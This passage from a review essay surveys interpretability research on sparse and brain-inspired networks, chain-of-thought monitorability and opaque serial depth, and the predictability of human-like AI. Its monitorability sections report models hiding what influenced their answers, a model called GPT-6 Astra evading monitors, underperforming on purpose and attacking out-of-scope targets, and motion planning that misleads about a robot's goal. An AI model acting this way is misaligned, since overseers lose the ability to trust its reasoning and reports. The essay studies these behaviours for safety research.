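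However, individual units in these networks responded to mixtures of variables. That code was also energy-efficient, so saving energy does not always produce the single-factor units that Whittington and colleagues found. A network can therefore have a tidy wiring diagram and still have units that are hard to interpret.

Later work on such networks has mostly measured their structure or their likeness to brains. Sheeran (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, calls their connections "readily interpretable" given the known constraints, based on how orderly the weights are. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) varied the number of units, but only from 50 to 200. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) takes positions and wiring from MICrONS, a detailed map of part of a mouse's visual cortex, and examines whether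 the real layout improves learning more than general biological inspiration does. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* found that a network with a spatial layout could predict recorded brain activity, provided the brain regions were in their true positions. The true layout therefore matters for resembling a brain, but this result does not show whether it makes the network easier to understand.

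### Sparse language models

The best evidence that fewer connections make a network easier to read comes from OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. In ordinary, or dense, transformers, nearly every weight is non-zero. One hypothesis is that they are hard to read because they use the same units to represent many concepts. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and, after each step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the activities to be non-zero.

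To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of units and connections, that could perform it to a fixed standard with the rest of the network frozen at its average activity. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task, which is good evidence that the model used it.

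The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. In an early layer, one unit detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Near the end of the text, a component that retrieves information from earlier words uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies its type. Those parts have a total of 41 connections to the network, few enough for a person to check each one.

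A more complicated circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. A long list dilutes this average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Such lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list made the sparse model fail too. These predictions are better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit, because they could have been wrong.

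*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) followed this up by examining single weights. It tested the coding model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the small dense language model Pythia-70m. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights were interpretable on their own, unlike in the dense models.

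### Is it sparsity or likeness?

The sparse transformers resemble brains in being sparsely connected, but their design does not draw on the study of brains. Deleting weights would make their circuits smaller even if brains were fully connected. To show that resembling a brain itself makes a network easier to read, researchers would have to compare networks that are equally sparse but differ in how brain-like they are.

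An experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to such a comparison. Setting $A$ to zero removes the effect of sideways distance and leaves an ordinary penalty on the size of weights. On a small test problem, that penalty alone gave a fairly sparse network with no clear modules, whereas the full method gave two clearly visible modules. Penalizing distance also let the researchers delete more weights afterwards for the same accuracy, so it did more than make the diagram neater. Location therefore seems to add something to sparsity. But Liu and colleagues mostly used a flat layout because it is easy to look at, rather than copying one from a brain, and they say that other geometries would work as well. The swaps only make the network easier to read, since they leave its calculations unchanged.

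Sparsity can't be the whole explanation either. When Whittington and colleagues replaced their constraints with a penalty that favoured sparse activity, independent factors stayed mixed, and one that favoured sparse weights did no better. The penalty on activity did separate mutually exclusive categories. Much of what matters in program code is also categorical. For example, a character either is an opening quotation mark or isn't. This may be why sparsity worked so well for Gao and colleagues, but that is a guess, and their models differed from Whittington's in many other ways.

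These results are a reason to try designing networks with few connections, local modules and non-negative activity. Engineers can build all of these with ordinary methods, and non-negative units are already standard. There is much less reason to copy the rest of the brain to make networks readable. Brains have limited energy and wiring, yet neuroscientists still find many neurons in them that respond to confusing mixtures of things.

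### Who can read these networks, and how large can they be?

The researchers mostly judged readability themselves, though Whittington and colleagues used a numerical score. Liu and colleagues looked at their own diagrams and called one the most interpretable "at least visually". Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also picked three circuits that looked simple and worked through them by hand, spending about a day on each. Even so, they doubt that anyone could have traced the bracket circuit without knowing the task in advance, because its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

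A fairer test would use people who had no part in building the networks. They could study a sparse model and an equally capable dense one, then predict how each would respond to unfamiliar inputs or to the removal of a unit. If their predictions were more accurate for the sparse model, given the same amount of time, it would be easier to read in a way that matters to engineers and regulators.

Size is a more serious problem. Most of the brain-inspired networks are tiny, and Liu and colleagues ran all their experiments on an ordinary computer processor in two hours or less. Gao and colleagues have built much larger ones. Encouragingly, they found that if the number of non-zero weights stays the same, a larger model is both more capable and easier to interpret. But they have not found a way to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

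Gao and colleagues' sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, but hope to build readable ones up to the level of GPT-3. Even then, the circuits for complicated behaviour would be enormous, and some behaviour may have no simple description.

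Developers could instead keep the dense model and use a sparse one to explain it, which would be cheaper because nobody would have to run the sparse model as a product. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activity of one into the activity of the other. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. The effect was weaker on a second task. The sparse model's circuits would explain the dense model only as far as the translation was accurate.

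## Does limited working memory make language models reason in readable text?

The readable networks that Gao and colleagues built are much smaller than the language models most people use. But those larger models already produce reasoning that people can read, because they usually work through a hard question in writing before they answer it. This written reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, can run to thousands of words. Models write it partly because a transformer can carry out only a certain number of steps in a row before it has to produce a word. This is probably the clearest existing case of a limit that makes a machine write out some of its reasoning, but the limit has much less effect on whether people can understand that reasoning or whether it includes everything that mattered.

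### Why a long calculation has to pass through the text

A transformer writes one token at a time. It computes each token through a fixed stack of layers, perhaps 60 of them, and each layer starts from the results of the one below. A layer can also use results from earlier tokens, but only those from lower in the stack. If the model reaches a result at layer 40 while working on one token, only layers 41 and above can use that result for the next token. Only the written token goes back to the bottom, where every layer can work on it. A chain of dependent steps too long for the stack therefore has to pass through the text at some point.

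People use paper in a similar way when they do long multiplication. To multiply 347 by 86, most people write down 347 × 6 = 2,082 and 347 × 80 = 27,760, then add the two to get 29,842. Without paper, they would have to remember the first product while working out the second.

"Limited working memory" is a loose description of a transformer's limit. Its memory isn't small in the way a person's is, since it can consult thousands of earlier tokens at once, along with much of what it computed about each of them. The limit is on how much it can compute between tokens. A transformer has to produce a token after each pass through its layers, whereas a person can think without writing anything for as long as their concentration lasts. Pupils also learn to lay out their notes so that a teacher can check them, while a model's notes only have to be useful to the model.

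An invented example shows how the limit works. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a model can do 20 such steps per token. On the first token it does steps 1 to 20 and writes down the result. It then does steps 21 to 40, and so on, until the tenth token gives the answer. The nine tokens before that have to carry intermediate results. For $N$ dependent steps and $k$ steps per token, the minimum number of such tokens is

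$$\lceil N/k \rceil - 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

A real model would probably need more tokens, since this assumes that it wastes no steps and that each result fits into one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single token can represent only 100,000 different results, so an arbitrary ten-digit number takes two. Writing nine full stops would not help, because a token that is the same for every result gives later steps no information about the result.

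The limit applies only when steps depend on each other. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a model could in principle add them in pairs, then add the 512 totals in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. So a task can require many calculations without the model needing to write out intermediate steps.

### The case for reading chains of thought

About 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and other institutions argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) that language models' limited working memory gives people a valuable way to supervise AI. They say that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory when a task is difficult enough, and that people can understand this text by default. They want developers to use automated monitors to read it and flag signs of harmful intent.

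Only part of this argument rests on the design of transformers. People can understand the text because of training. Models first learn to predict human writing, so they tend to use words in their reasoning much as people do. The argument also assumes that the most serious harms require long planning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for acts such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, but they leave the question open.

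Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's *need* to reason in writing from its *propensity* to do so. A model that could answer a question immediately may still write out its reasoning, which can be useful when the writing reveals what the model is about to do. Models have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before doing those things. But Korbak and colleagues can't say how many of these statements were necessary for the task and how many were just habit. The difference matters because training could remove a habit without making the model less capable.

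### Measuring how much a model can do without writing

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the limit as a model's *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. To calculate it, they break the network into simple operations on at most two numbers. Multiplying two numbers has a depth of 1, and adding four numbers has a depth of 2 because two pairs can be added in parallel before their sums are added together. A tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output has a depth of 9.

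For Google's Gemma 3 language models, the depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. These figures count individual additions and multiplications, and nobody knows how many of them make up a step of reasoning. A better arrangement of the same calculation might give lower figures. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the figure for the largest model.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

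$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and $S$ is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 60 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the layers would double the depth, while doubling the numbers per token would add only 240 to it.

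By this measure, no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Making ordinary transformers bigger will therefore not soon let them reason without writing out their steps.

However, depth is the number of steps, regardless of how much each one achieves. A child who has learned the times tables gets 7 × 8 in one step instead of adding up sevens. Developers can similarly train a model to do several steps of its written reasoning in a single pass through the layers. The model can then need less writing even though, as Sheffield and colleagues point out, its depth hasn't changed.

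### Reasoning in hidden vectors

A transformer represents information internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Choosing a single token discards most of that information. COCONUT, a system built by Hao and colleagues, keeps it by feeding the last vector back into the first layer in place of a token. The model can then reason for any number of steps without writing text. Another design, the looped transformer, runs the same layers several times before producing each token.

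Such changes can greatly increase opaque serial depth. If a model with a depth of 5,000 takes 1,000 steps in hidden vectors, its depth becomes five million. Writing ordinary text at the same time doesn't reduce this depth, because the long path through the vectors remains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how depth grows in several designs. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens, $H$ the number of hidden reasoning steps, and $D$ how many numbers represent each token. The formulas leave out constant factors.

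| Design | What carries results forward | How depth grows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Written tokens | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Network with recurrent layers | A hidden state that passes from each token to the next | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Reasoning in hidden vectors | Vectors fed back in place of tokens | $L\,H(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Lasting memory that people can't read | Stored vectors, which later sessions can read and rewrite | No limit set by $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

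The third row assumes that nobody can read the hidden vectors, and this assumption can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. DiffusionGemma, for example, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can understand what passes between rounds. If they can't, the depth is up to roughly 48 times greater, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

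In such cases, Sheffield and colleagues count a model's text as readable if the model first learned to produce it from material that people can understand, and if nobody later added new kinds of output or changed what the tokens stand for. They chose this rule because they wanted a crisp measure of the architecture, and it lets a company work out the depth before training starts. But text still counts as readable if it turns into gibberish during later training, so a low depth does not guarantee legible reasoning.

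Models' reasoning may become less legible. In the later stages of training, developers often reward a model for correct answers, whatever its reasoning looks like. Korbak and colleagues warn that more training of this kind could make the text less like ordinary English, much as the communicating agents in earlier experiments developed private codes. Rewarding tidy or harmless-looking reasoning is also risky, because the model may learn to write what developers like to see while reaching its answers in some other way.

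### What the text leaves out

Even clear reasoning can omit something important. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor (a person or another AI system) can determine a particular fact about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two aspects of it, legibility and coverage. Coverage is whether the text includes the reasoning a reader would need.

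Researchers often test coverage by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint when it changes the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The texts that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length isn't a sign of candour.

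Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time. Training method predicted a model's acknowledgement rate better than size did. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same texts gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But keyword searches found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so someone who reads the reasoning will usually learn more than someone who sees only the answer.

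These experiments don't test the sequential limit, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing any reasoning. The reasoning it does write may justify an answer it had already reached. If that were the only problem, written reasoning would be trustworthy on any task hard enough to require it.

### When the writing is necessary

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea on harder tasks. In one, a model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using up to 22 facts about a patient. The researchers counted written reasoning as necessary for a case only if the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the right diagnosis without it.

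They then removed one fact at a time and had the model diagnose the same patient again, up to 2,000 times for each version. If $p_1$ is the share of correct answers with the fact and $p_0$ the share without it, the fact must have influenced at least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the correct answers. Suppose a model is right 50 per cent of the time when it has the patient's sex and 40 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Then the patient's sex influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers, and at least a fifth of the reasoning texts behind those answers ought to use it.

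For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct diagnoses that needed written reasoning, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24 per cent. The reasoning almost never used either fact. The model sometimes repeated the patient's sex when listing the facts, but the researchers counted only texts that used it in the argument.

The model might have done the necessary reasoning in writing and let sex influence its answer only at the end, without writing that down. To check, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, up to the point where it settled on an answer. They then added the fact to the question, left the reasoning unchanged and had the model answer at once. The effect was only about 7 per cent of its usual size for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore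 came through the written reasoning, in which the model must have reached different conclusions without mentioning the cause. Similarly, people may read a job application more generously because of the applicant's name, then justify their judgement entirely by the applicant's experience.

The study used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues themselves report that two earlier sets of experiments, by Emmons and colleagues and by Greenblatt and colleagues, found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability when models had to write out their reasoning to do the tasks. To explain the difference, Bürger and colleagues suggest that a patient's sex can tilt a long argument slightly at many points, whereas a complicated plan needs many consecutive steps about the plan itself. They expect the second kind of reasoning, if long enough, to be visible in the text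 unless training has made the text illegible or taught the model to control it. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence reasonably well. If it is right, reading the text should be more useful for detecting elaborate plots than for detecting bias.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there.

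OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decrease to shorter reasoning, which often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed and was sometimes empty. When Astra wrote longer reasoning, the gap mostly closed, though not in every test. To measure how well models can control their reasoning text, OpenAI gave them arbitrary instructions for writing it, such as using only lowercase letters. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Writing in lowercase is harmless, but reasoning text that a model can shape at will is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer.

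Astra also relies less on written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models on competition maths problems without letting them write out their reasoning. It measured difficulty by how long people take to solve each problem. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

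It is not clear why this happened. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's calculations is within a factor of two of that of the 2023 model GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues still think a change of architecture may have contributed, because Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors and still fit that description. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and is still looking for the cause. If depth has changed so little, the maths result suggests that Astra does much more in each pass. A cap on sequential steps would then be a poor guide to how much a model can work out without writing out its reasoning.

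The limit still had an effect on the hardest problems. OpenAI told Astra to secretly solve maths problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens while it worked on software. A monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected the maths every time. This was easier than detecting an unknown plan, because the monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant maths. Even so, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside text about something else.

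On tasks that needed little or no writing, Astra could sometimes evade monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. It could also underperform on purpose without revealing this in its reasoning. In one test, merely telling it that a monitor would read its reasoning made it write less. Models can also act contrary to what they write. In the UK institute's simulated cybersecurity tests, Astra often wrote about which targets were in scope for its task and then attacked targets that were not. OpenAI emphasises that most of its own evidence on evasion comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

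The sequential limit therefore ensures that part of any sufficiently long chain of reasoning will appear in an ordinary transformer's text. It doesn't ensure that the text stays in plain language or that the reasoning is benign. Developers can preserve the limit by avoiding hidden-vector designs, but they also have to keep checking that people can follow what the model writes and that the text includes what influenced the answer. Even then, some harmful acts will escape notice because they take so little reasoning. Planning a theft might take a model pages of reasoning, whereas deleting a company's records can take a single command.

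## Can people predict human-like systems better?

When an AI system can act without writing out its reasons, people need another way to predict what it will do. They often predict each other's actions by imagining what they would do in the same situation. A driver who sees a pedestrian looking at a departing bus expects them to dash across the road, because the driver would do the same to catch a bus. Ying and colleagues argue that this method would also work on AI systems that reason and behave in human ways. Users could form an accurate picture of such a system, predict its actions and work with it using less mental effort.

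The argument sounds plausible, but most of the relevant experiments test something slightly different, such as how well a machine predicts people or adapts to them.

### Predictable and legible movement

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand cup of two that sit close together on a table. Someone who knows which cup it is going for will expect it to take the direct path. But for most of the way that path could lead to either cup, so it is little help to someone who doesn't know the goal. If the arm first swings out to the right, it reveals its goal much sooner, though anyone who already knew the goal would find the detour odd.

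Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, explain this as two inferences that run in opposite directions. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer expects from a known goal, and legible if an observer can work out an unknown goal from the motion. Their experiments confirmed that the two can conflict. (Predictability has a narrower meaning here than usual, since the observer already knows the goal.)

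*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a formula for legibility:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(g^{*}\mid \xi_{0\to t})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

Here $\xi$ is the arm's path, $T$ is how long the movement takes, and $g^{*}$ is the true goal. $P(g^{*}\mid \xi_{0\to t})$ is the probability an observer assigns to the true goal after watching up to time $t$, and $f(t)$ is a weight that is larger earlier in the movement. Suppose an observer judges the arm's goal at three moments, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the observer is 50, 60 and then 90 per cent sure of the right-hand cup when watching the direct path, that path scores 60 per cent. The curved path scores about 87 per cent if the observer is 80, 90 and then 100 per cent sure.

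The curve is a form of exaggeration, which is also a principle of Disney animation, as Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* points out. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far the exaggerated motion could stray from what people expect. Novice users found the robot's goal easier to identify when the motion stayed within this limit, but beyond it they became confused and much less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

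The arm does not have to be human-like for this to work. The mathematics assumes only that observers expect efficient movement towards a goal, and people see goals in very simple things. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a classic experiment in which people watched moving triangles and circles and described a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. The arm is legible because its planner models the observer, so a perfect copy of a human arm that always took the direct path would be less legible.

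In the thesis *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) found that predictable and legible motion helped people and robots do a physical task together and increased people's trust. Dragan also extended the method, which uses a model of the observer, to deception. A planner that can make it obvious that an arm is reaching for the right-hand cup can also make the arm appear to be reaching for that cup when it isn't.

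### Does a weaker chess program play like a person?

Chess offers a direct test of whether limiting a machine's computation makes it human-like. The best programs would beat almost anyone, so chess websites usually weaken them by capping how many moves ahead they search. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) examines whether this cap makes a program choose the moves that people choose.

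They took positions from games on the website Lichess and sorted them by the players' skill ratings (the average on Lichess is 1525). They then tested how well three kinds of program predicted the move the player had made. They used 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, each with a different limit on search depth, which counts each side's moves separately. Leela had learned chess by playing against itself. Maia, which they built for the purpose, does no search and consists of nine neural networks, each trained on 12 million human games from one rating band.

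| Program | Rating of the players it matched best | Share of their moves it matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
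| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |

Capping Stockfish's search depth made it weaker but no more human-like. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, including the versions meant as opponents for weak players. One of the strongest versions was the best predictor even of weak players. This is probably because people and shallow engines make different kinds of mistakes. An engine with a depth of five misses nothing within five moves but searches no further. A person may follow one exciting attack for ten moves and overlook a threat on the other side of the board.

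These results measure how well programs predict people, but the same rates apply when a player predicts a program's move by asking, "What would I do here?" The guess is right whenever the player and the program would choose the same move. In positions like these, a player would be right about half the time for a Maia trained on players of similar strength, and between 33 and 41 per cent of the time for Stockfish. Maia's advantage is real but modest, and nobody in the study made such predictions. People might also predict either program better once they had learned how it plays.

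Maia's likeness to people has limits too. It matches their moves, but *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that it does not explicitly model the thinking behind them. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the Maia trained on players rated about 1100 reached a rating of 1487 in fast games on Lichess, probably because it always plays the most common move and so avoids the unusual blunders that each person occasionally makes. An opponent who judged its strength by how ordinary its moves looked would underestimate it. Allie, the program in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), also imitates how long people think and when they resign.

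### Partners that expect human mistakes

Resembling a partner is not enough to work well with them. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, using two forms of team chess that pair a strong program with a weak one. In the tag-team form, a coin toss before each move decides which partner plays it. In "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with it. On both teams, the weak partner was the version of Maia trained on games by players rated about 1100.

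Leela was a worse partner than its strength at chess would suggest. One rival program looked two moves ahead and allowed for what its weak partner might do. With draws counted as half a win, its team scored 66.5 per cent against Leela's in the tag-team game, although the program scored only 14 per cent against Leela in ordinary chess. Another rival, a version of Maia that could search, scored 60 per cent in hand and brain but less than 1 per cent against Leela in ordinary chess.

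Likeness alone was not enough to win. When Maia made all its team's decisions in hand and brain, so the partners never disagreed, the team scored only about 40 per cent. Maia needed a stronger partner to correct its mistakes. That partner also had to be prepared for Maia's particular kind of mistakes, not just for weak play in general. Programs designed to work with Maia lost when Hamade and colleagues paired them with a weakened Stockfish that was about as strong as Maia but made different kinds of mistakes.

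The winning programs did not always help their own partners. In hand and brain, Maia with search made its partner's moves slightly worse but led the opposing team into more serious errors. A third program, which had trained in the tag-team game, set traps for the weak player on the other side and gave its own partner no measurable immediate help. Knowing how people make mistakes can help a program both protect and exploit them, and a high score doesn't show which it is doing.

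All of these weak partners were programs. People did play hand and brain with an AI partner in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), but that study was about how they switched between the two roles.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) paired people with AI partners in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Each of 60 people played in five kitchens with one of three AI cooks. Two had trained only with other AI cooks. The third had trained with a rough model of a human player, made by imitating recorded games. Teams with the third cook did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

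Carroll and colleagues attribute the improvement to adaptation. In a ring-shaped kitchen, cooks trained without human data usually stuck to one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The third cook, when carrying onions, tended to go whichever way the person had left free. It had learned what to expect from people, which is different from behaving like them. In simulations with a stand-in for the human player, a cook that only imitated people usually did better than the cooks trained without human data but worse than the one trained to work with a human model. Ying and colleagues cite this experiment in support of human-like AI, but it is better evidence for AI that understands people.

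Training with an erratic human model might also have helped by preparing the cook for a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. The explanation became harder to dismiss after *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), in which a cook trained on varied conventions for sharing the work scored higher with users in the ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner did on average. But the variety has to include what people want as well as how they move. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wanted to make tomato soup and an AI partner that ruined it by adding onions.

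People can also learn to predict a machine that is nothing like them if it is consistent. In the smallest kitchen, the AI cooks trained without human data always carried soup out by the same route, even when someone was standing in the way, and players learned to stay off that route. Designers can make prediction easier by showing what the machine is likely to do next. The interface in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), for example, uses arrows to show where the AI cook is likely to go.

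### When familiar answers mislead

Outside games, people often have to decide which jobs to give a system after seeing it do only a few. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then revised their estimate after seeing how it had answered a different question. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

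The participants' expectations would make sense for people. Somebody who can do university physics can almost certainly do school arithmetic. But Llama-2 70B, one of the models tested, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It correctly identified which position a footballer was playing after several swaps, then failed on an almost identical question. It also correctly identified what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two people had done something clearly wrong, when one had stabbed somebody and the other had taken away his son's games.

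Because of such gaps, a more capable model can perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users of the first model soon learn to ask it only arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. Users of the second see it solve hard problems and trust it with all three subjects. If they ask equal numbers of questions on each, a third of its answers are wrong.

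To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations fitted each one:

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b).$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the probability that a person gives to a correct answer. The number $\alpha$ sets how much it matters for a person to doubt the model when it will be wrong. A value of 1 suits someone who will use the model if it is more likely right than wrong, and a value of 99 suits someone who wants to be 99 per cent sure that it is right. With scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, GPT-4 scored best of eight models for the first kind of user, at 0.569, and worst for the second, at 0.379.

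This reversal is suggestive but not strong evidence. Alpaca, a far weaker model, had the best score for the cautious user, and that score was only 0.392. The scores also depend on a statistical model's estimates of what people would believe, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. All eight models are now old, and Vafa and colleagues expect people's beliefs to change with experience. The individual failures are more convincing because real participants had become more confident about the questions that Llama-2 then got wrong.

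### Trust in a human manner

A human-sounding style can raise people's expectations of a system before it has done any work. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They warn that people may respond to a chatbot as though it had a human-like mind even when they know it is a program. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, sorted the human-like features of chatbot answers into 17 kinds, including apologies, expressions of sympathy and references to thinking. Citing earlier research, they say users may mistake such features for real intelligence or emotion, and then trust the system too much and think less critically.

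Díaz and colleagues likewise report that a human-like form can suggest abilities a system lacks. But they cite evidence that seeing human qualities in a machine can help people judge how far to trust it, and that the effects depend on the setting. Karami and colleagues classified text, and Díaz and colleagues asked technology workers for their views, so neither measured how much unwarranted trust a human manner produces.

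Clear movement can have a similar effect. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites research in which legible motion made people feel safer around robots and trust them more. A robot arm that shows early which cup it will take gives people more time to stop it, but it may still drop the cup.

These mistakes come from the habit of inferring one trait from another, which works well with people. A person's manner, knowledge and way of thinking usually go together because they belong to one mind with one upbringing. If a colleague apologises for an error and explains how it happened, she probably understands it and will try not to repeat it. A machine can be trained to apologise without understanding the error, so its next answer may contain the same one.

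Imagining yourself in a machine's place should therefore help you predict its behaviour only if the process producing that behaviour is similar to your own. Suppose a program works out 47 × 6 by adding 240 and 42. A person can then predict that it will take longer on 47 × 68 and that it is most likely to make a mistake when adding up the parts. Now suppose another program looks up its answers in a table but writes out the same steps. It will take no longer on 47 × 68, and it will make errors wherever the table is wrong. Both programs look equally familiar, so people will probably be as confident in their predictions about the second as about the first. A developer could check whether such confidence is justified by asking people to predict a system's answers to unfamiliar problems and to say how sure they are. If a more human-like design makes people more confident but no more accurate, it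 has made the system more dangerous to rely on.

Even a machine that thinks exactly as people do can surprise them if its objective differs from the one they assume. For example, a chess player who predicts moves by imagining being the opponent normally assumes that the opponent wants to win. But some players lose on purpose to lower their rating before a tournament with prizes for weaker players. Against such an opponent, this method gives confident but wrong predictions, even if the two players think alike.

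## Could human-level limits on memory, speed and energy keep an AI safe?

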